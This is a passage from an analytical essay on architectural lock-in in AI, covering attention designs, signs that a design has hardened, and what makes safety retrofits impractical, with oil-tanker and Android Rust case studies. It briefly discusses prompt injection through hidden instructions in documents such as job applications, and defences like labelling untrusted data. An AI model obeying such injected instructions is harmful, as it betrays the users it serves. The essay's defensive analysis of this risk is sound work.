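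Immature infrastructure was one reason M2 used full attention, but not the main one. Sun, in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, wrote that "the real bottleneck is the limitations of evaluation". The hybrid had scored as well as full attention on the standard tests of the time, but at a larger scale it was clearly worse at complex multi-step reasoning. The team devised a new measure for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up, but they did not know whether the measure would still be reliable for a bigger model, or what other weaknesses they had missed. Finding out would have taken a great deal of computation, which linear attention was supposed to save.

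Infrastructure was the next problem. Existing forms of linear attention often left the GPU waiting for data, even in training. They were more sensitive to rounding when the chip stored numbers at low precision. They also needed new solutions for prefix caching and for speculative decoding, in which a server uses little compute to draft several tokens and has the main model check them together. In theory, linear attention needs less compute than full attention after a few thousand tokens, which is not long for a modern model, but these problems kept MiniMax from achieving that saving. Sun thought they could all be solved. LMSYS (2025), which develops software for serving models, concluded more broadly that efficient attention needs evaluation, data and infrastructure to mature together.

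MiniMax had also tried to convert a model that used full attention to one in which many layers look only at nearby text. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the company's technical report, reports the results after further training on hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. A general-knowledge score went from 85.5 to 85.6, but the score on one test with texts of 128,000 tokens fell from 90 to 72. Sun argued that a model develops its ways of finding distant information early in pretraining, and that later training can hardly change them. If this is right, trained weights are a specialised asset too, and a costly one.

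However, other results suggest that the difficulty depends on the design. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that also combines full attention with layers restricted to nearby text. Its developers found that such hybrids could match or beat full attention if the model could pay little or no attention to any of the text when none of it was useful. Sun had denied that this explained MiniMax's trouble, so the two teams' results remain hard to reconcile. Lai and colleagues, who include Sun, then converted a test model late in its training. After it had learned from 2.6 trillion tokens with full attention, they switched it to their sparse design and trained it on another 400 billion. On texts of 128,000 tokens it averaged 72.1, against 72.0 for the model that had kept full attention. It did somewhat worse on some other tests, such as grade-school mathematics, where it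 scored 73.7 against 76.2.

MiniMax used the sparse design in M3, released in June 2026, less than a year after the company had returned to full attention. M3 did not go back to linear attention. Lai and colleagues say they chose the sparse approach to "maximally reuse existing software and hardware infrastructure". Existing infrastructure seems to have influenced which alternative MiniMax chose, without keeping the company on full attention.

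Existing hardware, tools and skills did not prevent the use of linear attention elsewhere either. Five of the eleven leading open-weight models that Tan and colleagues compared in September 2026 use linear or similar layers. All eleven can still look up individual earlier tokens, so the newer mechanisms have supplemented that part of the transformer rather than replaced it.

 

Sun's worry about evaluation would apply equally to an architecture proposed for safety reasons. Developers know a lot about the weaknesses of the design they already use. Before switching to a safer one, they would want to know that it had not lost some ability that no benchmark covers, and they could learn this only by training it at full scale.

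### Whether anyone made a mistake

The QWERTY keyboard is the most famous example of lock-in. Christopher Sholes arranged the letters in 1873 to stop his machine's typebars from jamming. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David argued that typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, which offices bought because typists knew QWERTY. The layout therefore remained the standard, although August Dvorak had designed a much better keyboard in the 1930s. David repeated a claim that typists who switched would recover the cost of retraining within ten days of starting.

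In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis reviewed the typing experiments and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. Three ergonomic studies they cited put Dvorak's advantage at 2.3%, 5% and 6.2%, which may well be too small to justify retraining. If so, people keep using QWERTY because switching would waste money, rather than by mistake.

Their wider objection is that economists had used the term "path dependence" for very different situations. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, distinguish three degrees:

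- First-degree: an early choice has lasting effects, but the result is as good as any alternative.
- Second-degree: the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known this at the time.
- Third-degree: the choice is bad, and people knew enough to make a better one that was feasible.

They count only avoidable errors against markets, and they think such errors require unusual conditions. In an example they take from Arthur, the first adopter gets a payoff of 10 from technology A and only 4 from B, but B improves faster and overtakes A after 30 adoptions. If adopters know this and expect many others to follow, they can choose B from the start. If nobody knows it, choosing A is unlucky but unavoidable. If only a few people know it, they can buy the rights to B, subsidise the early adopters, and earn the money back from later ones. With 100 adopters, by their calculation, an owner of A could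 profitably spend up to 1,450 on subsidies and an owner of B up to 2,090, so the better technology should win.

The defeat of Betamax supports them. Sony had almost no competition in the American market for nearly two years, a lead that could have locked in its format under Arthur's model. Then RCA began to sell VHS machines that could record for four hours, and VHS was outselling Betamax within months. Buyers abandoned the leader because they wanted to record whole films and football games.

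The objection is a good reason to doubt claims that an inferior design won by accident, including claims about the transformer. Anyone who says a better architecture lost the hardware lottery should be able to explain what it would do better and why none of the world's richest companies has paid to develop it. MiniMax did pay for new kernels once it expected them to save enough computation.

Liebowitz and Margolis's argument is less reassuring about safety. They count benefits to society as a whole, but they rely on private profit as the remedy. An owner can recover the cost of subsidies only if later adopters benefit and will pay. Many of the people whom an unsafe AI system might harm are neither its developers nor its customers, so a safer design could be better for society and still unprofitable to promote.

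A design choice can be a problem now even if nobody was at fault for making it. The designers of GPT-2 had little reason to think about hidden instructions in job applications when they put tasks and data into a single stream. This looks like second-degree path dependence, and developers of today's models still have to deal with the consequences. Liebowitz and Margolis would reply that it is right to leave a flaw alone if repairing it costs more than the harm the repair would prevent. That is true, but the cost of the repair depends partly on how much people have built on the design in the meantime.

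### AI that writes kernels and ports code

Much of the work of switching designs is rewriting software, and AI has become good at that. In early 2025, Ouyang, Guo and colleagues tested models on 250 tasks in *KernelBench*, and the best matched PyTorch's speed on fewer than a fifth. That May, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models repeatedly propose changes to a program and keep the ones that score well. It made a kernel used for training Gemini 23% faster. By 2026, AI was also doing much of the routine work around experiments. According to Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, MiniMax estimates that its M2.7 model handles 30 to 50% of the daily work of refining its reinforcement learning, including reading logs and debugging code.

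*When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) describes a way of working in which engineers write down what a program should do, and AI agents derive the code and tests from that description. If this becomes normal, the code will be less of an asset to protect. A team that wanted to move to another chip could keep the description and have agents rewrite the rest.

But AI also improves the designs that people already use. AlphaEvolve sped up an existing implementation of attention by up to 32.5%, which makes it harder for alternatives to attention to compete. Coding agents also learn from existing code and tend to reproduce its patterns. *LLMs Love Python* (Twist, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) asked models to start projects for which Python was a poor choice. The models used Python in 58% of cases and never used Rust, a language designed for fast and reliable programs.

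MiniMax's training of its own coding agents shows both effects. The company collected changes to public programs on GitHub and built a working environment for each, so that an agent could attempt the change and run the tests. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* reports that building these environments was less reliable for languages other than Python, because their tools and dependencies vary more. Without a correction, the agents would have had more practice with what was already popular. MiniMax therefore had agents write, run and correct the setup scripts for languages such as Java, Go and Rust. AI can thus reduce the bias towards existing tools if people choose to put effort into it.

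The gains are probably largest where a computer can check the result. A new kernel has to give the same answers as the old one in less time, and an agent can test this in moments. Finding out whether a new architecture has lost some subtle ability takes far more resources, and for MiniMax this was the bigger obstacle. Making kernels easier to write would have solved the problems that Sun already considered solvable.

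AI could lower or raise the 0.1 that each earlier adopter adds in Arthur's model. If agents can quickly recreate for any design most of the tools that a popular one has accumulated, the figure might fall to 0.02. People who prefer the less popular design would then stay with it until it was more than 100 adopters behind, instead of 20. If agents mainly make popular designs easier to use, the figure might rise to 0.2, and those people would switch once their design was more than 10 adopters behind. Both could happen in different layers of an AI system. The specialists who design architectures tell their agents exactly what to build, so AI should make switching easier for them. Most developers who build products on top of models have no strong view about interfaces and will accept whatever the agent suggests, which will usually be the most common one.

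## Signs that a design has hardened, and what they show for AI

Arthur's model specifies how much each adopter adds to a design's value. Nobody knows this number for a real industry, so anyone judging how far a design has hardened must rely on indirect signs. Seven are reasonably easy to measure: the share of leading models that use the design, the performance that alternatives lose at equal cost, the diversity of research, how well existing chips run other designs, how many programs depend on an interface, whether laws mention the design, and forecasts of its replacement.

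Some of these signs change before switching designs becomes expensive (leading signs), while others change only afterwards (lagging signs). Leading signs are more useful to people who want to add a safety property while they still can, but they are more likely to be false alarms.

### What developers build

The share of new models that use a design is the most direct sign that it has hardened, but this sign appears late. By the time most developers have adopted a design, they have usually bought and written a lot to go with it, and the 50% test adds another four years to the delay.

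A design's share also depends heavily on what one counts. In *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, Raschka tallies the mechanisms in 138 models, most of them with downloadable weights. All but one, a small model called xLSTM 7B, use attention in at least some layers. But only four, including GPT-2, still rely mainly on the classic form, which performs many lookups in parallel and stores separate data for each. In the most common family, with 96 models, several lookups share the same stored data to save memory. Attention, the transformer's central mechanism, therefore has a share of 99% or 3%, depending on whether one counts every variant or only the classic form.

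A definition between these extremes is more informative. In the lists in Raschka's tally, about 90 of the 138 models have at least some layers that attend only to nearby or selected tokens, or that replace full attention with something else. In 31 of these models, the replacement is linear attention or another mechanism that keeps a running summary. Full attention in every layer was the normal design a few years ago, but now only a minority of the models in the tally use it, even though the tally includes many older models.

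The collection can also mislead. As Raschka explains in *Inside the LLM Architecture Gallery*, it grew out of diagrams drawn for articles, and it covers only the part of each model that handles text. It lists each release separately, so a popular design is counted again whenever someone releases an adapted version. BTL-3, for example, is a small add-on to Qwen3.6-27B, and both are on the list.

More importantly, the companies with the strongest models mostly don't publish their architectures. Open models are not far behind in ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched a score on 3 December 2026 that a proprietary model had reached 93 days earlier. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a hybrid with linear attention. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind and uses attention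 throughout, with some layers restricted to nearby text. So different designs can get within half a year of the frontier, but this doesn't show which designs the frontier models use.

One sign of hardening is the performance gap between an established design and an alternative when researchers train both with the same data and computing power. This gap can signal hardening years in advance. If the alternative performs equally well, developers have a reason to switch as soon as it offers some other advantage. A growing gap means the established design is becoming harder to replace.

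For a long time the evidence favoured the transformer. The writer Gwern compiled a bibliography of dozens of proposals for making attention more efficient, and concluded in mid-2023 that none had displaced the standard transformer outside a few niches. Gwern also cited research in which many proposed modifications, tested side by side, produced smaller gains than their inventors had reported. One likely reason is that researchers tune their own design more carefully than the one they compare it with. Comparisons can also be biased against new designs, because thousands of people have spent years tuning the transformer.

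The gap for attention has since become small. MiniMax's sparse design matched full attention on long texts and did slightly worse at some other tasks. Moonshot went further and put linear attention into Kimi K3, the base of K3.1 Pro. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka (2026) describes K3 as essentially a scaled-up version of a model from the previous year, with 2.8 trillion weights instead of 48 billion. A company is unlikely to enlarge a design 58-fold if it expects to lose much by it. No leading developer has published a comparable test of a change to AI's deeper layers, such as training a language model this large without backpropagation. The lack of such a test is weak evidence of hardening, because it suggests that nobody thinks the experiment is worth the money.

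### What researchers study

New designs come out of research, so a narrowing of research today should mean fewer alternatives in a few years. *A narrowing of AI research?*, by Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022), is the main attempt to measure this. They downloaded 1.84 million papers, dating from 1986 to August 2020, from a large online preprint archive. They selected the nearly 89,000 papers whose authors had filed them under AI or machine learning, and added papers from other fields that used the same technical terms unusually often. They then used an algorithm to sort the words in the abstracts into 750 topics, and discarded those that were too general or too hard to interpret, which left 557.

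They measured diversity in three ways. Balance is about how evenly the papers are spread over the topics. If $p_i$ is the share of topic $i$, one version uses the concentration index

$$H = \sum_i p_i^2 .$$

Four topics with a quarter of the papers each give $H = 0.25$. If one topic has 85% and the others have 5% each, $H$ rises to 0.73, which means less diversity. The Rao–Stirling measure also takes into account how different the topics are, by multiplying the shares of each pair by the distance $d_{ij}$ between them:

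$$R = \sum_{i \neq j} d_{ij}\, p_i\, p_j .$$

Topics count as close if they often occur in the same papers. The Weitzman measure arranges topics in a tree by similarity and adds up the distances in the tree, regardless of how many papers each topic has. A field in which nearly everyone works on deep learning would still score high if a handful of people kept publishing on very different ideas. This is useful for assessing lock-in because an idea that a few people still work on is easier to revive than one that has been lost.

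Balance and Rao–Stirling diversity rose strongly after 2012 and then stayed roughly level from 2017. Weitzman diversity followed a smoother path and levelled off earlier in most versions. Klinger and colleagues repeated the analysis with a different way of finding AI papers, a different topic algorithm, and an equal number of papers from each year. They generally found the same rise followed by stagnation, with a decline in some cases. Their data show that AI research stopped broadening while it was growing enormously (60% of the papers date from after 2018), but it's a stretch to say that it narrowed.

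Their comparison of companies with other institutions is also less conclusive than it first appears. In equal-sized samples, papers with a company-employed author were less diverse as a group on every measure. But when they compared 188 individual organisations and allowed for how much each had published, only three of the twelve estimates for balance and Rao–Stirling diversity were clearly different from zero. The narrowest organisations included MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley as well as Google and Microsoft. Perhaps large, prestigious AI groups tend to work on similar things whoever employs them.

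The study has two further problems as a sign of hardening. Its topics include applications as well as methods, so papers applying the same kind of network to medical scans, advertising and Covid-19 would count as diversity. Its data also end more than two years before ChatGPT's release, so they don't cover the present boom.

A rough modern substitute is to apply the balance measure to Raschka's 138 models. Of these, 106 have neither linear-attention nor recurrent layers, 31 combine such layers with attention, and one has no attention. This gives $H = 0.64$, so the models are about as concentrated as if they were split evenly among $1/H \approx 1.6$ designs. A few years ago, when nearly every model belonged to the first group, $1/H$ would have been close to 1. On this evidence, architectures have recently become more diverse, though the result depends on how one groups the models and concerns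 finished models rather than research.

### What has come to depend on the design

Chips are an early sign because their designers must commit to a design about two years before the chips are in use. The names of chip components are a poor guide, as Nvidia's Transformer Engine shows. A better sign is the fraction of an alternative's theoretical saving that engineers achieve on a real chip. For MiniMax's sparse attention, that fraction was between a quarter and a half. Some of the loss comes from immature software rather than the chip, so the fraction should rise as engineers improve the kernels. If it stayed low after several years of work, or fell with each new generation of chips, that would be much stronger evidence that the hardware had closed off the alternative. For now, the chips make other forms of attention less attractive without ruling them out.

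An interface hardens as more programs depend on it, so hardening can be tracked by counting those programs or the companies that support the interface. This count is an early sign because it starts to grow while the interface is still easy to change. It can mislead if it includes every program that mentions a standard, even abandoned experiments. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to tools and data sources, in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the following year. When direct competitors adopt the same interface within months, it is probably becoming hard to change.

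The format in which programs send requests to a model is more entrenched. In October 2026, the programmer Simon Willison tried Kimi K3.1 Pro on the day it appeared, using a command written in August that works with any service that accepts OpenAI's request format (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Nobody had to adapt anything, although the model had a very different architecture and came from a different company in another country. A standard interface evidently makes the architecture behind it easier to replace, because the programs that use the interface can stay the same. It also makes the interface itself harder to replace, which matters for dangers that come from how instructions and data reach the model.

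Laws usually lag, because legislators describe the technology already in use. Once in force, however, a law can make switching designs harder, for instance if a new design falls outside the tests that companies know how to pass. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 mentions neither transformers nor attention. It defines a general-purpose AI model by the range of tasks it can do, and includes as an example models trained on large amounts of data with "self-supervision at scale". (In self-supervised learning, a model learns from answers already contained in the data, as when it predicts the next token of an existing text.) A model falls under stricter rules by default if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. The Act thus leaves architecture open, but its rules rest on the assumption that the most capable models will need very large training runs.

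### Forecasts and the Rush–Frankle wager

Forecasters can take all the other signs into account, so their estimates ought to be a leading indicator. The best-known forecast about AI architecture is a bet between two machine learning researchers, Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush. The Manifold market *Is attention all you need?* reproduces the terms. Frankle wins if a "Transformer-like" model still has the best results on most benchmarked natural language processing tasks on 1 January 2027, and Rush wins otherwise.

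Users of the forecasting site Metaculus have been estimating Frankle's chances since May 2024. They put the chance at 72% in October 2024, 92% in August 2025 and 98% that November. Some of this increase would have happened even without new evidence, because less time remained for a rival to appear. At a constant rate of risk, 72% would have risen to about 85% (the square root of 0.72) once half the remaining time had passed. The rest of the increase suggests that the forecasters became more confident in the transformer.

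That question had only 13 forecasters in October 2024, though, and 19 in November 2025. A related Metaculus question, *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art*, had more forecasters, and its forecast moved less. It was about whether architectures derived from the transformer would still lead language modelling in December 2025. In January 2025, 62 forecasters put the probability at 87%, and shortly before the question closed, 66 put it at 94%.

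It is harder to explain why traders on Manifold, who bet play money on the same proposition, were so much less confident. In a copy of the market from August 2025, they gave Frankle a 56% chance, while Metaculus users gave him 92%. His chances on Manifold later rose only to 64%. One explanation is that play-money markets with about 130 traders are not very accurate, especially when people must tie up their money for years. Another is that the traders were partly betting on how somebody would interpret "Transformer-like". One trader asked about Jamba, a hybrid of attention and a recurrent design called Mamba. On Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?*, somebody asked whether Mamba itself was a transformer. A third market, Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027*, explicitly lists required components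 and permitted modifications to prevent such disputes. It stood at 63%, but had only about ten traders.

Models from 2026 show why the definition of a transformer matters. GLM-5.3-Flash, another Chinese model, borrows from two competitors. According to *Kimi 和 DeepSeek，为什么出现在同一张模型架构图里？* (李, 2026), an article on how attention designs have begun to recombine, 34 of the model's 45 layers use Moonshot's linear attention. Most researchers would probably still call it a transformer, because it keeps the overall arrangement of layers and some real attention. But someone who considers attention between all pairs of tokens essential to a transformer could object that about three quarters of the layers lack it.

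With less than four weeks to go, Frankle looks very likely to win on any ordinary reading of the terms. A win would be weaker evidence of hardening than it seems, because the proposition can remain true while developers replace most of what made the original transformer distinctive. A comment from a trader who had bet against Frankle and then sold is more interesting evidence. The trader had come to expect that researchers would mostly give up looking for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning instead. A design can last because the people who might have replaced it have found more rewarding work. This has not happened everywhere, since Moonshot worked on both new architectures and reinforcement learning in 2026, but the mechanism is plausible, and benchmarks would not reveal it.

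### Six layers in late 2026

No single sign is enough to show that a design has hardened, and the signs apply to different layers of an AI system. Here, a layer counts as hardened if all leading developers use the same design and replacing it would make several kinds of complementary assets worthless. A layer is hardening if most leading developers use the same design and more and more things depend on it, but a capable developer could still choose another. A layer is open if developers have recently changed its design from one model to the next without much trouble.

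The most firmly settled design choice is training neural networks with gradients, the corrections that backpropagation calculates for each weight. All 138 models in Raschka's collection learned this way, including the one without attention. Software and chips already suit it, and machine learning courses teach it from the start. A rival method would have to be enormously better to be worth the trouble of switching.

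Next-token pretraining is nearly as settled, although its role is shifting. The leading open models still begin with it, but it is expensive, so developers have reason to get as much as possible out of each base model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new flagship as K3 with much more post-training, so Moonshot produced the best open model without repeating pretraining. Alternatives such as diffusion, in which a model refines many tokens together instead of writing them one after another, would have to compete with base models that companies have already paid for.

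Attention is changing faster than anything below it. Ian Barber, who worked at Meta when it was developing the first Llama models, recalls in *LLMs are complicated now* (2026) that those models were a clean stack of identical transformer modules. Current models mix several kinds of attention and route different tokens through different parts of the network. Kimi K3 shows how much a developer can change at once. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* describes the model as built on two innovations, the company's form of linear attention and a new way for layers to draw on the results of earlier layers. Raschka says the second improves performance a little and adds about 4% to the cost of training. K3 also omits the explicit word-order signals that most language models since GPT-2 have used in at least some layers.

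*月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reports that Moonshot replaced some of K3's full-attention layers with sparse ones after pretraining, so that K3.1 Pro would need less compute for long texts. Sun of MiniMax had thought that later training could hardly change how a model finds distant information. The K3.1 Pro conversion and MiniMax's own later one suggest that this view was too pessimistic, at least for sparse attention, which can still look up individual tokens.

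This variety offers only limited reassurance about safety. Barber attributes it largely to the pressure to make models cheap to run, and Raschka observes that nearly all of K3's new components are there for efficiency. Developers have shown that they will rebuild attention to save money. It is unclear whether they would accept similar costs and risks for an architecture whose only advantage is safety, and so far there is no comparable example.

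Mixture of experts is a newer convention. A standard transformer uses every weight to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides a large part of the network into many smaller networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. This lets developers build a much larger model without a matching increase in computation. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights for each token, or 3.7%, and Raschka's *Percent Active Parameters per Token* gives 3.1% for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Every major open-weight model at the frontier in 2025 and 2026 uses this design, according to ByteByteGo's *The Architecture Behind Open-Source LLMs*.

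So mixture of experts easily passes the 50% part of the test, but too little time has passed to judge the four-year part. Much of the software for serving large models now has to spread experts over many chips and send each token to the right ones. This software is an investment in the design, but a developer who returned to an ordinary network would mainly pay more for computation. The design of the experts is also still changing. For example, K3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra both compress the data that goes into the experts.

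Reinforcement learning for reasoning has spread even more quickly. Moonshot trained K3.1 Pro on hundreds of domains together and says it had to improve everything from the training framework to the isolated environments in which the model practises. These environments and their automatic checks are a new kind of complementary asset. They tie a company to the general method of learning from checkable results, but much less to a particular algorithm. The company could also use most of them to train a model with a different architecture.

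The gains make developers unlikely to stop. On a leaderboard based on more than 17,500 real sessions with AI agents, K3.1 Pro did 5.1% better than the average model, compared with 0.9% for K3. Moonshot also changed some of the attention layers, so the extra training may not account for all of the improvement. Developers have not yet settled what reinforcement learning should reward, or whether the resulting reasoning must stay in readable text.

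At the top, agent interfaces are hardening while the models beneath them change. For example, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the download page for Kimi K3.1 Pro, gives instructions for running the model with two common open-source tools, one of which has to run some of Moonshot's own code to handle the new architecture. Once the model is running, other programs can still communicate with it in OpenAI's format.

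That format already divides a message into parts and labels them, for example as text or as an image. Somebody could add a label for untrusted data, which older programs would not use. This would be easier than replacing the format, but those programs would give a model no warning about a malicious document. The protection would be incomplete until everyone who maintains such a program updated it.

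Business arrangements are converging as well. Ferràs-Hernández, Nylund and Brem (2023), in *The Emergence of Dominant Designs in Artificial Intelligence*, used theories of industrial organisation, networks and strategy to predict what design would become dominant in AI. They concluded that it would depend on innovation in business models as much as in technology, and would include AI as a service, where customers pay to use a model that somebody else runs.

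Their argument was theoretical, but it has held up well. Moonshot gives away the weights of K3.1 Pro, but even a heavily compressed copy takes up about 1.4 terabytes, far too much for an ordinary computer, so most people will use it as a service. Willison notes that the company charges $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million of output, the same as for GPT-6.1 Sol. When a model is offered as a service, the provider can add a filter or replace the model for all its customers at once. But customers also build their own products around the service, which gives them a reason to object when its behaviour changes.

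| Layer | State in late 2026 | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Networks trained by gradients | Hardened | No rival at the frontier; software, chips and education all assume it |
| Next-token pretraining | Hardened | Leading open models start from it; base models are expensive and developers reuse them |
| Attention in at least some layers | Hardening | Present in 137 of 138 models, but hybrids need less and less of it |
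| The type of attention in each layer | Open | Developers mix several types and have changed them even after pretraining |
| Mixture of experts | Hardening | Standard in large open models, but only for a few years; going back would mostly cost computation |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | Hardening as a practice, open in its methods | Large gains and growing investment in training environments; rewards and algorithms still vary |
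| Agent interfaces | Hardening | Competitors share the same formats, and a growing number of outside programs depend on them |

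## What makes a safety retrofit impractical

Moonshot and MiniMax both changed the attention in models that had already done most of their learning, so a late change to a design is not always impractical. People use that word loosely, though, often for anything expensive or unpopular. An exact definition has to start from a requirement: how safe the system must be, by what date, and how much of its other functions users would give up. A safety retrofit is then impractical if every known version of it fails in at least one of these ways:

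- It cannot reach the required level of safety.
- It costs more than replacing the design.
- It damages functions that people rely on by more than they would accept.
- It works only if many parties move together, and they cannot do so in time.

Whether a retrofit is impractical depends heavily on the safety requirement. When Zverev and colleagues applied a rotation to data, about one attack in twenty still succeeded on one benchmark. Some companies could accept that rate, but a company that can tolerate only one in a thousand could not. A retrofit can also damage other functions. For example, MiniMax's first attempt to convert a finished model to a form of attention that needs less computation, though not a safety measure, gave poor results on long texts. Adding a label for untrusted data to OpenAI's message format would face the coordination problem.

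A practical retrofit can still be a waste of money if it prevents little harm. When a retrofit is impractical, replacing the design may be too expensive as well. If so, people must either live with the danger or stop using the product.

### What a retrofit costs

The cost of a retrofit is the sum of four terms:

$$C = C_{\text{part}} + C_{\text{tests}} + C_{\text{base}} + C_{\text{coord}}$$

$C_{\text{part}}$ is the cost of redesigning the component, and $C_{\text{tests}}$ is the cost of re-testing everything that depends on it. $C_{\text{base}}$ is the cost of replacing or rebuilding the installed base (all units already in use). $C_{\text{coord}}$ is the cost of getting separate adopters to change together.

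Suppose a redesign costs $1 million, re-testing costs $10,000 for each product that depends on the part, and replacement costs $100 per unit. With 10 dependent products and 1,000 units, the first three terms total $1.2 million. With 1,000 products and a million units, they total $111 million, although the redesign itself still costs $1 million.

Coordination problems are harder to estimate. If each of 20 companies independently has a 95% chance of adopting a new standard on time, the chance that all of them do is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. Real companies watch one another, so a market leader's decision can make the others much more or much less likely to adopt the standard.

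Hardening raises the last three terms, because more products depend on the part, more units are in use and more adopters have a say. The redesign itself doesn't necessarily take more work, and AI that writes kernels may well reduce that work. An engineer who looks only at the part can therefore mistakenly believe that a fix is easy.

How much of the total cost people have to pay also depends on what they retrofit. They can alter an existing unit, such as a ship already at sea. They can change only the next generation, which removes $C_{\text{base}}$ and lowers the cost in the example from 111 million dollars to 11 million, but the old units go on doing harm until they wear out. Or they can change the surrounding system of tools, standards and working practices, which may protect old units without rebuilding them or make a new generation easier to adopt.

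### Oil tankers

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil. Like nearly all tankers at the time, it had a single hull, so one layer of steel separated the oil from the sea. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which required new tankers to have two hulls with a space between them and single-hull ships to leave American trade in stages between 1995 and 2015. GAO's *Maritime Industry* (2000), a report by Congress's auditors, notes that the oldest and largest ships would generally leave first.

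Congress also told the U.S. Coast Guard to write interim rules for existing ships that would protect the environment as far as was "economically and technologically feasible". The Coast Guard analysed the costs and benefits of several structural changes but required none of them, according to the National Academies Press' *Conclusions and Recommendations*, a chapter from a 1998 review of the law. Owners had to follow new operating rules from November 1996, but they did not have to alter their ships' structure. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Oil Pollution Act of 1990 Phase-out Requirements for Single Hull Tank Vessels* (2000) confirmed that a ship with only new double sides, or only a new double bottom, kept its original phase-out date.

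Under international rules, an owner could keep an old single-hull tanker in service from age 25 to 30 by only partly filling some of its tanks, a retrofit that needed no new steel. The oil then pressed on the bottom of the ship with less force than the sea outside, so if the bottom tore, water would flow in instead of oil flowing out. This improved safety but reduced the amount of cargo the ship could carry.

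Building the next generation of tankers with double hulls was affordable. The National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) estimated that a double-hull tanker cost 9 to 17% more to build and 5 to 13% more to operate and maintain. Replacing the world's roughly 3,000 single-hull tankers with double-hull ones and running them for 20 years would cost about 30 billion dollars more than doing the same with new single-hull ships. That is 10 million dollars a ship, but only about 10 cents a barrel of oil. Many owners would have scrapped their old ships before the legal deadline anyway. Helton (2014) observed in *A Final Farewell to Single-Hull Oil Tankers* that the remaining single-hull ships were at the end of their working lives by the last American deadline, 1 January 2015.

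This approach was slow. Double-hull ships made up 4% of the world's tankers in 1990 and only 10% in 1994. In 2004, halfway through the phase-out, the single-hull Athos I hit a submerged anchor in the Delaware River. The Maritime Executive's *A Final Farewell to Single Hull Oil Tankers* reports that the ship spilled more than 263,000 gallons.

The new design had its own flaw. More than half of the smaller double-hull tankers (under 160,000 tons of carrying capacity) had cargo tanks spanning the full width of the ship. The National Research Council calculated that in an accident these ships would lose about twice as much oil on average as double-hull ships with divided tanks. Four of the 19 double-hull designs it analysed could become unstable during loading or unloading. All of these ships complied with the rules, which regulators had developed for single hulls. The Council called for better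 rules urgently, because owners were about to order many new ships that would last 25 to 30 years. Changing the next generation of a design can therefore entrench a new mistake if the standards stay the same.

It is uncertain how much oil double hulls have kept out of the sea. Spills in American waters fell between 1991 and 1995, but the National Research Council could not attribute the decline to the double-hull rule, because the first single-hull ships did not have to retire until 1995. The Council based its case for the design on calculations of how much oil would escape in collisions and groundings.

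### Android's old code

Much of Android, Google's operating system for phones, is written in C and C++, languages in which a small mistake can let a program read or overwrite memory it should not touch. Attackers exploit such mistakes to take over devices. In 2019, these memory-safety flaws accounted for 76% of Android's known vulnerabilities.

For decades, engineers had tried to protect the existing code by patching flaws after discovery, making them harder to exploit, and building tools that feed programs unusual inputs to find flaws early. Google (2024) credits these methods with real improvements, but they cost money every year and never removed the source of the problem. From about 2019, the Android team began writing new code in memory-safe languages, including Rust, which rules out most of these flaws before a program can run. It left most of the old code unchanged except for bug fixes.

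One might expect the old code to remain as dangerous as ever. But people keep finding and fixing its flaws, and they add few new ones if they seldom modify it. If flaws last $\lambda$ years on average and the chance of finding each one stays constant, the fraction left after $t$ years is

$$e^{-t/\lambda}.$$

If flaws last 2.5 years on average, as Google assumed in a simulation, five-year-old code has $e^{-2}$, or about one seventh, as many flaws per line as new code. A broader study of open-source software implies a slower decline, to a bit under a third. In Google's simulation, the total number of flaws fell sharply even though the amount of unsafe code was still growing.

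The real figures followed the same course. Memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, when they made up 24% of the total (The Hacker News, 2025). *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that their share fell below 20% in 2025. The team was also making the old code safer during those years, so the new languages may not account for all of the decline, but Rust code has had far fewer of these flaws. Google's historical figure for C and C++ is about 1,000 memory-safety flaws per million lines. In roughly 5 million lines of Rust, it had found one, before release. Even if nine more were hidden there, the rate would be two per million lines.

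This retrofit had two advantages over the double hull. First, Rust code can work alongside C++ code in the same program, so the team could switch one piece at a time. Google funded tools and a million-dollar grant to make the two languages easier to combine, and this change to the surrounding system kept the need for coordination low. Second, the safer code took less work. Reviewers spent about 25% less time on changes written in Rust, and engineers had to withdraw medium-sized and large changes about a quarter as often.

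Additions to the old system were still useful. Android's memory allocator, which assigns memory to programs, puts guarded areas around some blocks. These would have prevented attackers from exploiting the one flaw found in Rust.

### Nuclear reactors

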